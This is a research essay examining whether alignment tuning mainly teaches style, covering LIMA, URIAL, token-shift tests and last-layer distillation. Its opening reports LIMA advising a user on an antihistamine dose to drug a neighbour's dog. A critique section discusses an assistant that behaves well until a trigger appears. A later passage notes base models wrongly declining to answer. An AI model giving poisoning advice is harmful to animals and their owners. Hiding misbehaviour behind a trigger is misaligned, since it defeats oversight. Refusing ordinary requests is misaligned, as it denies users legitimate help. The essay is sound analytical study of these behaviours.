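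LIMA's training data included only 13 examples of refusals. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and did worse when the intent was only implied. When one user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog and asked for a substance that would look natural, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave notes on dosage. Zhou and colleagues present these results as a test of the effect of the 13 examples, but they report no result for LLaMA 65B without them, so the results don't show how much the examples contributed. They also don't settle whether refusing is a format. LIMA refused when a request looked like the ones in its training data and often failed when the harm was harder to recognize. This could mean that it had learned the form of a refusal better than the judgement behind it, but that is a guess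 from ten prompts.

### From liked answers to "almost all knowledge"

Zhou and colleagues wrote that LIMA's results "strongly" support the hypothesis, and they kept the conclusion about "almost all knowledge" in the abstract when Zhou and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference. The argument seems to go like this:

1. After tuning on 1,000 examples, LIMA gives answers that people often like as much as those of heavily tuned models.
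2. A thousand examples cannot contain much of the knowledge in those answers.
3. So LIMA learned nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining.
4. So language models in general learn nearly all of their knowledge in pretraining.

I think the second and third steps are sound, but they depend on the volume of pretraining data rather than the preference study, and would hold even if people had hated the answers.

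The fourth step depends on the preference study, which can't support it. We can infer little about what a heavily tuned model learned in tuning from what a lightly tuned one learned. If LIMA had matched GPT-4 on tests of knowledge and skill, and the two had started from equally good base models, we could reasonably have concluded that GPT-4's extra tuning taught it little. But raters preferred GPT-4's answers 57% of the time and LIMA's 18%, and their preferences reflected tone and layout as well as knowledge. Nobody outside OpenAI could compare the base models.

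The evidence for the weak version has a different gap. To find out what tuning mainly changes, researchers have to compare a model before and after tuning, but the five baselines did not include the untuned LLaMA 65B, perhaps because it often doesn't answer the question. With a suitable prompt, it might have given most of LIMA's answers in a less polished form, which would have supported the weak version, or it might have got many more answers wrong than LIMA did.

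*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, also from May 2023, examined open models tuned to imitate the outputs of commercial ones. The tuning improved the models' style, persona and instruction following, but they fell short on factuality, coding and problem solving, and crowd workers had trouble noticing these weaknesses. The results largely agree with Zhou and colleagues, since they suggest that such tuning mainly teaches style and that a more capable assistant needs a better base model. But they also mean that a crowd-worker study like LIMA's could report near parity between two models that differ greatly in ability. Raghavendra and colleagues later drew a similar lesson from their tests of LIMA's data and called for objective, task-specific tests alongside win rates.

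### An earlier experiment that did measure knowledge

For the few-examples claim, Zhou and colleagues cite *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), which has the same last-named author, Omer Levy. Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues tuned Google's T5 model in four sizes, from 77 million to 3 billion parameters, on 32 to 2,048 examples of each of 12 tasks. They trained 7,680 models in all and scored them against known answers.

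The effect of more examples depended on the task. On TriviaQA, where the model must answer trivia questions from memory, going from 32 to 2,048 examples changed the score by less than two points, while going from the 250-million-parameter model to the 800-million one roughly doubled the score. More examples helped a great deal on tasks where the model reads a passage or picks from a list. On SQuAD 2, a test of finding answers in a passage, the 800-million-parameter model's score rose from 39.4 to 78.9. GPT-3 scored 69.8 with examples in its prompt and over 200 times as many parameters.

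Kirstain and colleagues then removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, and most of the benefit of extra examples disappeared. In their example, a model that has to name the capital of Micronesia must have encountered the name Palikir before, while a model choosing between Rome, Tokyo, Yaren and Palikir can rule out the two famous capitals and guess. They hypothesize that a model can learn answering strategies such as elimination from a small dataset, but can learn new facts that way only if the training answers overlap with the test answers.

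This is better evidence about knowledge than anything in the LIMA study because the questions had right answers. It supports the strong version for facts, since 2,048 trivia questions could hardly have taught a model the answers to different ones. It fits the weak version poorly, because elimination is a way of working out an answer, not a style of writing one. "Format" in this paper means the type of question, whereas Zhou and colleagues use it for the form of the response. The results give the few-examples claim only partial support. On SQuAD 2, the 800-million-parameter model scored 70.5 with 512 examples and was still improving at 2,048, so a few hundred were useful but not enough. T5 is much smaller than LLaMA 65B, and larger models may need fewer examples.

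### The LessWrong critique and its replies

The anonymous figures in the table above come from the most detailed early critique of the LIMA paper. The critic calls the paper "straightforwardly misleading" and objects first that it relies on human judges and includes no benchmark tests. The critic argues that users care whether a chatbot can pass a law exam or write working code, and that researchers normally run many such tests because any single one may not measure what they think it does. The next objection is that the headline percentages add ties to wins.

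The critic also argues that developers use RLHF to make models safe and consistent, not to win on an average prompt. A chatbot that gives slightly better answers but abuses its user one time in ten is worse overall, yet it could come out ahead in LIMA's comparison. This objection seems right to me. Zhou and colleagues sampled one response per prompt, which cannot show how often a model goes badly wrong, and they concede that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can produce a weak answer from LIMA. On safety, the critic points out that Zhou and colleagues wrote most of the test prompts themselves and didn't give the 30 sensitive ones to the other models. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether LIMA's 80% rate of safe responses is good or bad.

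The critic's last argument is theoretical. A base model has learned to imitate every kind of writer on the internet, including harmful and deceptive ones. A small set of well-behaved examples is consistent with both an honest assistant and a deceptive one that behaves well until some trigger appears, so tuning on those examples cannot rule out the deceptive one. The critic thinks reinforcement learning could, at least in theory, because it no longer trains the model purely to predict text.

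One commenter replied that the hypothesis is not about *ensuring* good responses, so this last argument does not refute it. The critic answered that the argument was aimed at the corollary, and that if a small set of examples is not enough to tune a model, the hypothesis is false, whatever it means. This inference is valid, but it doesn't show which part of the hypothesis is wrong. The critic also conceded that Zhou and colleagues never define "sufficiently", so a model that responds safely 80% of the time might meet their standard.

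Other commenters defended the method. One thought human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks, since test questions can leak into training data and many benchmarks are badly designed. The same commenter added that GPT-4, as the best model available, was a very demanding comparison. Another said that existing alignment tuning is very unlikely to improve the capabilities measured by two of the critic's suggested benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense). The critic agreed that these don't test alignment and said they were only examples of using a standard test for each ability. But if that commenter was right about tuning as it was in 2023, the missing benchmarks might well have helped Zhou and colleagues' case, because the strong version predicts that scores stay flat through tuning.

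## Does tuning mostly change stylistic words, and can a prompt do the same?

In December 2023, Lin and colleagues compared models before and after tuning, one token at a time. The LIMA study, which used a different model, had not made this comparison. Lin and colleagues reported that a base model and its tuned version would choose the same token at most positions in an answer, and that the differences were mostly in stylistic words. They then showed that a prompt could produce much the same behaviour without tuning.

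### The token-shift test

The test has four steps:

1. The tuned model answers a question by greedy decoding.
2. At each position, the base model receives the same question plus everything the tuned model has written so far, and ranks every token in the vocabulary by probability.
3. The researchers look up the rank that the base model gave to the token the tuned model chose.
4. If the rank is 1, the position is *unshifted*. If it is 2 or 3, the position is *marginal*. Anything lower is *shifted*.

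Suppose the tuned model answers a question about France with "Sure! The capital is Paris." The base model might rank "Sure" fortieth, since few web pages follow a question with that word, so the first position is shifted. But given the question and "Sure! The capital is", the base model will almost certainly rank "Paris" first.

Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 questions. On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and at 92.2% the chat model's token was among the base model's top three, which leaves 7.8% shifted. They also tested two more 7B pairs, Llama 2 with Vicuna and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct, whose tuned models had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. They give the shifted share as 5–7% in one place and 5–8% in another, but only the second range includes the 7.8%.

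The shifted words were mostly openers such as "Thank" and "Hello", connectives such as "However", words that begin a list, and refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot". In the example Lin and colleagues print, the answer, "Chihuahua", and the facts about the dog's weight and length are almost entirely unshifted.

Ranks are a coarse measure, so they also used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $P$ is the tuned model's distribution over the next token and $Q$ is the base model's, it is

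$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when $P$ favours tokens that $Q$ makes unlikely. If the tuned model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the base model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.19. If the base model gives them 0.01 and 0.99, it is about 3.2.

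The KL divergence fell as the answer went on. The base model's average rank for the tuned model's token dropped below five soon after the fifth token, and its probability for that token came close to 1 by the end. Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning matters most for the first few words. This makes sense if a base model mainly lacks a cue about what kind of text to write. They report that the words "Thank you for asking! The" were enough for the base model to continue the answer fluently.

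If we count changed words, this is good evidence for the weak version. It also supports the strong version as far as facts are concerned, because an opening like "Thank you for asking! The" contains no information about dogs.

### What the test leaves out

The test gives the base model the tuned model's answer so far at every position, so the base model never has to write an answer by itself. Even if it would have chosen a wrong token, its next prediction still starts from the tuned model's text. This hardly matters for a question about dogs, but it matters a lot for a long calculation, because the earlier words contain the work. A base model that can finish the last line of a solution might never have reached that line.

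Small differences in probability also add up. Suppose a solution needs 50 particular tokens in a row, and the base model gives each a probability of 0.9. All 50 positions are unshifted, so the test finds no difference between the two models. Greedy decoding would produce the whole chain every time, because each token is the most probable one, but sampling from the base model would produce it with a probability of only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. If tuning raised each token's probability to 0.99, that chance would rise to about 61%, and the test would still count every position as unshifted. The example somewhat understates the base model's chance of success, since most answers can be worded in many ways, but it shows that tuning can make a model far more reliable without changing any top-ranked token.

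The middle category has a similar weakness. Lin and colleagues describe tokens ranked second or third as still likely to be sampled, but a second-ranked token can have a probability of 1% if the first has 98%. The headline 5–8% share of shifted tokens also leaves these positions out. Counting every position where the two models' top choices differ raises the share for Llama 2 to 22.3%.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that 22.3% is not negligible, and that a change to a small share of tokens need not be simple. A weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which 5% to change, and how, could be very complicated. Similarly, when a question has one right answer, a single rare token can decide whether the response is correct.

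*ADEPT* (2025) provides a control for this test. It studies continued pretraining, which means training a model on further text, usually to add knowledge, and applies Lin and colleagues' categories to MMLU, the academic multiple-choice test. Ordinary continued pretraining shifted only 5.6% of positions in one comparison and 4.4% in another. These shares are about the same as those for alignment tuning, even though this training was meant to teach the model something. A low share of shifted tokens is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned nothing new.

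### Token shifts in reasoning models

Lin and colleagues tested chat models from 2023. Several groups have since run the same test or a similar one on models trained to reason at length before answering.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with much smaller models from the same family. The models again disagreed mostly on stylistic words, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Over the course of the answer, disagreement fell to about 20% of positions, then rose to about 30% and stayed there, whereas between an ordinary chat model and its base it kept falling. Most of the disagreement came at the start of sentences, dropping from about 40% to 15% over the first few tokens. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following.

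Model size is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. The base model in this comparison had only 1.5 billion parameters, but a reasoning model of the same size agreed closely with the large one throughout. It is less clear that "wait" is a stylistic word. It can be a verbal habit or the point at which the model goes back and finds its mistake.

Experiments that swap tokens between models are more informative, because they measure the effect of the shifted tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a variant of KL divergence that treats both models alike and cannot exceed $\log 2$. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, more than 83% of positions showed almost no divergence under one training method and more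 than 98% under a more conservative one.

The team then let the base model write and replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices. The more tokens they replaced, the closer its accuracy came to the trained model's. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers lowered accuracy to the base model's level. So the gain in correct answers depended on a few positions, and the large share of unchanged tokens is a very poor measure of how much the training achieved.

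Other groups found much the same with smaller models and different methods. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) reports that, for Qwen3-0.6B, about 8% of tokens account for the marked disagreement between a base model and a reasoning model, and that letting the reasoning model make a few early decisions recovers much of its performance. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) steered base models on around 5–12% of tokens and recovered roughly 76% of performance for models trained by reinforcement learning, but far less for models that learned to reason by imitating another model's answers.

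These results count against the weak version if we measure tuning by its effect on correct answers. They fit the strong version better. The Alibaba team found that reinforcement learning mostly moved probability between tokens the base model already ranked among its candidates, and seldom brought in new ones. But a base model might almost never produce a long sequence of tokens even if each one is plausible, as the 50-token example shows, so this finding doesn't settle whether it already had the skill.

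By a count of shifted tokens, reinforcement learning is also more superficial than supervised fine-tuning, even though it is the method that critics of the hypothesis cite most often. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports 78.9% unshifted and 5.5% shifted positions after supervised fine-tuning, which is close to Lin and colleagues' result for Llama 2, but 95.1% and 0.2% after reinforcement learning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also found much lower KL divergence after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, using Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning likely causes smaller shifts because it trains a model on its own outputs, which start out as text the base model would write, while supervised fine-tuning trains it on text from other sources.

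### URIAL: three examples and a list of rules

If tuning mostly teaches a style, then showing a base model that style in a prompt should work nearly as well as tuning it. Lin and colleagues tested this with a prompt they call URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment"), which describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and then gives three questions with answers. The same 1,011-token text goes in front of every new question. Because the text is so short, Vergara-Browne and colleagues can treat this kind of prompting as one way of finding a short program for a task.

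The answers are deliberately written to engage with the question first, use a numbered list where appropriate, and finish with a friendly summary. The prompt also includes an example of a refusal. One of the three questions is how best to torture a friend who stole some money, and the answer is a refusal that expresses sympathy for the user and suggests going to the authorities.

The researchers tested URIAL on 1,000 instructions from existing datasets. GPT-4 graded answers to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded answers to 200 harmful ones on safety. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with only a question-and-answer template and 4.33 with URIAL, while its chat version, tuned with RLHF, averaged 4.47. With URIAL, Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its official tuned version, and Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74, compared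 with 4.67 for its official tuned version.

Llama 2 7B's factuality score rose from 3.14 to 4.16, although the prompt contained no facts that would have helped with most of the questions. The model must have already had the knowledge and failed to use it, as the strong version predicts. The result supports the weak version less than it seems to, because changing only the style of the answers should not have made them more accurate, unless the judge partly rewarded style.

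Scores near the top of the scale don't separate strong models well. GPT-4 scored 4.80, only 0.06 more than Llama 2 70B with URIAL, though hardly anyone in 2023 would have said the two were nearly equal in ability. Lin and colleagues found that the open models, including those with URIAL, were clearly behind OpenAI's on coding and mathematics. They say tuning may still be necessary for those tasks and for agents. URIAL therefore supports the weak version for ordinary assistant work, which is most of what the 1,000 instructions cover. Other researchers have since looked for the effect of tuning inside the model by changing only its last layer.

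### Zhao and colleagues' reply

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models. They used MT-Bench, in which a model scores answers to a question and a follow-up question from 1 to 10. Only 8% of Lin and colleagues' test set came from MT-Bench. The table shows some of the results.

| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned version | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned version |
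|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first turn, URIAL won only with Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, and Lin and colleagues had used both. So their original result holds up but doesn't extend to newer or stronger models. They had suggested that tuning matters less when the base model is good. The GPT-4 and Llama 3 results suggest the opposite, perhaps because the developers of those models had also become better at tuning.

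The second-turn scores are much worse, partly because the prompt's examples contain no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73. First-turn scores improved with more examples but levelled off after 10 to 30. The best prompt they found for Llama 3.1 8B, after searching 100 candidates for useful additions, scored 7.81 against the tuned model's 8.27. That score is probably slightly inflated, because they chose the examples by their effect on MT-Bench itself.

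Their most surprising finding concerns decoding. Lin and colleagues had used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, with a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. With these settings and no examples, the base model Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, against 7.00 with URIAL. Its score depended heavily on the temperature, while the tuned model did about equally well at every temperature. Much of the prompt's apparent effect on this model therefore came from greedy decoding. This does not hold for every model. In Lin and colleagues' own test, greedy decoding with a bare template left Llama 2 7B far behind.

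The decoding result fits the arithmetic of the 50-token chain. A base model's most likely path may be good, but sampling soon leads it off that path, and tuning seems to raise the probabilities enough for the model to stay on it. This supports the strong version, since the good answer was already the base model's most likely one. It fits the weak version less well, because making a model reliable differs from teaching it a style.

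Zhao and colleagues also took the examples apart to see which pieces mattered. The figures below are first-turn scores for Llama 3.1 8B with URIAL's three examples:

- With no examples, the model scored 6.25, and with the three questions and their correct answers it scored 6.95.
- With the answers alone, it scored 6.83.
- With the questions alone, it scored 4.48, well below its score with no examples.
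- With each question paired with an answer from a different category of task, it scored 3.73.

Answers without questions worked almost as well as complete question-answer pairs. They show the model what an assistant's answer looks like but not how to get from a question to an answer, so the model must already be able to do that. This is some of the best evidence for the weak version, at least for single questions of this kind.

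They also compared prompting with supervised fine-tuning on the same examples. With Mistral 7B v0.2, the two did about equally well on the first turn with up to 50 examples. Fine-tuning kept improving beyond that, up to the 4,000 examples available. It was also clearly better on the second turn, even though its examples had only one turn. The continued improvement counts against the few-examples claim if "sufficiently" tuned means as good as the official tuned model. It is only weak evidence against the strong version, because the prompt may have failed to bring out an ability that the base model has.

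### Following instructions without learning to

Hewitt and colleagues reached the same conclusion about answers by training models. They trained on the answers from LIMA's examples without the instructions, then compared each model with a version of itself trained on the complete examples. A 50% win rate would mean the two were equally good. Llama 2 7B won 43.3% of the time after training on answers alone, against 2.4% for the untuned base model. For OLMo 7B, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

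To see why this works, they checked whether a base model gives the real answer to an instruction a higher probability than a good answer to a different instruction. Llama 2 7B did so 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after. The base model could already match answers to instructions, but it gave those answers too little probability to produce them.

Tuning does not seem to have to teach what good answers look like in general. Models trained only on poems, or only on worked solutions to GSM8K problems, also began to follow many kinds of instructions. A Llama 2 7B model tuned on GSM8K won 23.7% of comparisons on general questions, although it often ended its answers with the four hash signs and a number that mark the final answer in that dataset. Training on chess games did not work, and that model answered nearly everything with more chess games.

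The last experiment involved no training. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules by hand and combined them with the base model by multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $w$ is the next token, $x$ is the text so far, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first rule makes the end of the answer more likely as the answer gets longer. The second changes the probabilities of 15 fixed tokens, for example by lowering "I" and "We", which base models tended to use when wrongly declining to answer. The third penalizes tokens that the answer already contains. With these rules Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of the time, and without any one of them it won between 10.4% and 16.3%.

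This partly answers their own chess objection. Deciding which tokens to change could have been very complicated, but for basic instruction following it seems to be simple. The result is strong evidence that the base model already had this ability, and it suggests that a model can start answering questions without learning even a style. However, a win rate of 24.4% is far from parity, and the opponent was a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on only 1,030 examples. Hewitt and colleagues say that only one of the three answers they print from the rule-based model is really good.

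They also raise a worry that applies to every experiment on base models. Developers increasingly put instruction data into pretraining, so a "base" model may already have had some of the tuning it supposedly lacks. Llama 2's pretraining may have included such data. OLMo's developers did not intentionally include any, and OLMo gave similar results, so the worry probably doesn't undermine this study. It is more serious for recent models, where a prompt might bring out behaviour learned from instruction data rather than ordinary web text.

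### Can a base model give the tuned model's own answers?

A prompted base model could score well even if its answers were very different from its tuned version's. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) therefore compared the answers themselves in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, using open-ended questions such as how to improve one's time management.

Lake and colleagues first examined whether tuning suppresses information, since five answers from a tuned model tend to resemble one another much more than five from a base model. They found that the content tuning removes is mostly unhelpful, and that a single tuned answer often covers the useful points of several base answers. On controversial yes-or-no questions, the base model usually took one side, while the tuned model more often presented both. They interpret this as selecting and combining what the base model already produces. That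 is close to Zhou and colleagues' "subdistribution of formats", but combining several partial answers into a complete one changes what a reader learns as well as the layout.

Lake and colleagues next tried to reproduce the answers of Llama 2 7B's chat version by prompting the base model. They measured similarity as the share of word stems that two answers have in common. With the best prompt, the base model's answers had a similarity of 0.33 to the chat model's on one set of questions, compared with 0.34 among the chat model's own answers. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning captures the useful part of a base model's behaviour without extending it, which is the strong version of the hypothesis applied to assistant answers.

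The figures are less impressive because the best prompt included a GPT-4 summary of the chat model's answer to the same question, which gave the base model the rough content of its answer. The comparison also seems to use the best of the base model's five attempts but the average similarity among the chat model's answers, which favours the base model. Prompts that contained the chat model's answers to other questions, but no summary, matched the chat model less closely.

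Lake and colleagues also left out coding and other tasks with narrow solutions, and tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters. Their results are decent evidence that tuning adds little to what a small model can write about time management or a scientific controversy. Tasks with a right answer would need a different test, because two solutions can share nearly all their words and still reach different results.

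## How much of tuning's effect can a change to the last layer reproduce?

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze all of a base model except its last layer and trained that layer to copy the tuned model's probabilities. They then measured how much of the tuned model's improvement this recovered, including on tasks with right answers. They call what the last layer can reproduce "superficial knowledge" and the rest "deep knowledge".

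### Copying the tuned model with one matrix

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each position in the text, the stack produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state, which summarizes what the model has computed so far. A final matrix, the "last layer" in this experiment, turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

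Let $f_b$ be the base model's stack and $W_b$ its final matrix, and let $f_a$ and $W_a$ be the tuned model's. Chen and colleagues add a trainable matrix $\Delta W$ to $W_b$ and look for the one that minimizes

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_a f_a(x_t)\big)\;\Big\|\;\mathrm{softmax}\big((W_b+\Delta W)\, f_b(x_t)\big)\Big),$$

where $x_t$ is the text up to position $t$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which Lin and colleagues also used.

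Each token has its own row in the matrix, and its score is that row multiplied by the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state is two numbers, 1 and 0.5. If the row for "##", which opens a heading, is (2, 0) and the row for "To" is (1, 1), the scores are 2 and 1.5. Between these two tokens, the model gives "##" a 62% probability and "To" 38%. If training adds 1 to the first entry in the row for "To", its score rises to 2.5 and the percentages swap. In other contexts, "To" also gains when the first number is large, but not when it is zero. The effect of the change can therefore depend on context, but only on what the frozen layers have already encoded in the hidden state.

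Copying another model's probabilities in this way is called distillation. Chen and colleagues chose it because fine-tuning on a new dataset could have taught the base model things the tuned model never learned, and they wanted to measure only what alignment tuning had added. But if the tuned model learned a new fact during its own tuning, and the last layer had room to store it, they would still count that fact as superficial. The last layer has plenty of room, since its matrix has about 131 million entries in Llama 2 7B, nearly 2% of the model.

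### How much came back

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and the percentage of answers that were both true and informative on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. The last column is the gain from the new last layer divided by the gain from full tuning. For Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, that is (14.0 − 3.7)/(23.0 − 3.7), or 53%.

| Test | Base model | Untuned | New last layer only | Fully tuned | Share of gain recovered |
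|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 53% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 | 62% |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 22.4 | 27.7 | 44.0 | 25% |
| GSM8K | Qwen 3B | 63.8 | 67.0 | 72.3 | 38% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 7B | 34 | 66 | 68 | 94% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 13B | 23 | 55 | 71 | 67% |
| TruthfulQA | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 33 | 64 | 75 | 74% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen 3B | 40 | 65 | 74 | 74% |

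Chen and colleagues report that, averaged over two Llama 2 models, changing the last layer recovered 58% of tuning's gain in mathematics and 78% on TruthfulQA. The 78% matches the figure from pooling the two models' gains, while averaging their separate shares gives 80%. Either TruthfulQA average combines two quite different results. With the changed last layer, the 7B model answered two fewer questions correctly than its fully tuned version, which could easily be chance on a test of only 100 questions, and the 13B model answered 16 fewer.

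In mathematics, changing the last layer recovered roughly half of the gain from full tuning on Llama 2 but only a quarter on Mistral. The share for Qwen is imprecise because full tuning added only 8.5 points.

Changing the last layer also beat two simpler methods on mathematics. Llama 2 7B scored 4.9% with URIAL, Lin and colleagues' prompt, and 5.8% after fine-tuning on LIMA's examples. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the last layer had trained on the tuned model's probabilities for 1,000 other GSM8K questions, and neither simpler method included any such training.

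### Refusals and tone

On safety, the new last layer reproduced the full effect of tuning in the Llama 2 models. Chen and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful requests and had a GPT model grade the answers. The untuned 7B model got the worst grade on 66% of its answers, and the untuned 13B model on 80%. The fully tuned models and the base models with a new last layer never got that grade. Toxicity scores from a separate classifier fell from 0.77 and 0.85 to zero. In Mistral, the new last layer reproduced nearly all of tuning's effect, cutting the share of worst grades from 92% to 12%, compared with 6% for the official tuned version.

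Changing the last layer can make a model refuse harmful requests but still answer ordinary ones, such as maths problems, only if the hidden state already differs between the two. The base models could therefore already tell most of these requests apart and lacked only the tendency to refuse the harmful ones, which fits both versions of the hypothesis well. However, the paper does not report how often the models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the results provide little evidence about borderline cases.

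URIAL, which contains a single example of a refusal, did nearly as well, with 7% and 5% of answers getting the worst grade. Models fine-tuned on LIMA's data got the worst grade on 84% and 82% of requests, more often than the untuned models. LIMA's 13 refusals may have been too few among 1,000 examples that mostly teach a model to answer whatever it is asked. So even where the weak version holds, a small set of examples is not always enough.

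As in Lin and colleagues' test, the base and tuned models differed most at the start of a response. The new last layer brought the KL divergence close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens, but a gap remained later in the response. The opening matters most because every answer goes through it, while few answers reach any particular later passage. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives this mathematically.

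Chen and colleagues also trained a more limited correction that receives only the base model's highest token scores, not its hidden state. They learned it from Llama 2 7B and attached it to the 13B model, which stopped giving answers with the worst safety grade and improved from 6.6% to 16.8% on GSM8K. Because the correction carried over to a different model, it probably consists of a general manner of answering rather than skills. The 13B model gained more than the 7B model (10.2 points against 7.4), perhaps because it already had more ability for the correction to bring out.

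### The right style and the wrong sum

One GSM8K problem is to find the total cost of 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen mini cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen mini cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. Llama 2's base model added the three prices and answered $203. The tuned model opened with "To find the total cost", worked out subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, and added them up to $694, which is correct. The base model with a new last layer also opened with "To find" and got the same three subtotals, but added them up to $894.

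Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning improves reasoning and the integration of context, and that a change to the last layer can't supply these improvements. The bakery problem is weak evidence for this, because changing the last layer fixed the serious mistake (ignoring the quantities) and left one wrong digit. Given the tuned model's working, the base model's first choice for that digit was 8, while the tuned model wrote 6. The researchers ran each model once with greedy decoding, so we can't tell from their scores whether the base model could sometimes do the sum or never could.

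Another of their examples is more convincing. The question is how far a man runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The base model and the version with a new last layer both answered 180 metres because they left out the "three times a week", though the second laid out its answer much more neatly. The tuned model gave the correct answer, 540 metres.

On the Llama 2 models, the weak version explains about half of the gain in mathematics if working step by step counts as style. Counting it as style is generous, since changing the last layer nearly quadrupled the 7B model's score.

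### Is the last layer the right place to draw the line?

Chen and colleagues' formula doesn't restrict $\Delta W$ to stylistic words, although they describe superficial knowledge as simple "token restyling". $\Delta W$ can raise the score of one city above another just as it can raise "To" above "##". The TruthfulQA results suggest that it did change the content of answers, since the share that were both true and informative almost doubled in the 7B model. The hidden states probably already contained the information needed for these better answers, and the new matrix elicited it where the old one had not.

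Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) made an even smaller change in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They froze the model and used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train a single vector, a few thousand numbers added to the hidden state. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector placed just before the final matrix closed more than half of the gap in mathematics performance between the base model and full training. It mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Supplying that word alone, a superficial change, raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's effect. The same method closed only a modest part of the gap on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the favoured word was "Step".

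Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to tie the word "superficial" to the last layer. The final matrix can only take weighted sums of the hidden state, so the experiment detects only knowledge that a weighted sum can extract. A base model may have other knowledge that a prompt, or a small change elsewhere in the network, would bring out. When they adapted Olmo 3 7B to GSM8K, training only the last layer required a much longer program than other methods and still scored worse.

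This objection seems right. The experiment is still useful, but the 53% for Llama 2 7B is better evidence that at least half of the gain came from abilities the base model already had than that the rest came from new ones.

### Where in the network does tuning make its changes?

The last-layer experiment shows what a change to one matrix could achieve, but ordinary tuning can change the whole network. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) compared the final matrix before and after tuning and found it virtually unchanged in Gemma-2-2B but clearly different in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Google's tuning must therefore have given Gemma-2-2B its assistant manner by changing other parts of the network, even if a new last layer could have imitated much of it. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that the base and tuned versions of the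 larger Gemma-2-9B had similar internal states on web text, but that these diverged in the later layers when the prompt gave instructions.

A change deeper in the network doesn't necessarily add a new skill. Sinii and colleagues also tried their vector at other layers, one at a time, and at many of them it recovered a large part of the gain from full training. A vector placed just before the final layer did better than one placed after it. A few thousand numbers can't hold much mathematics, so these vectors must mostly bring out what the model could already do.

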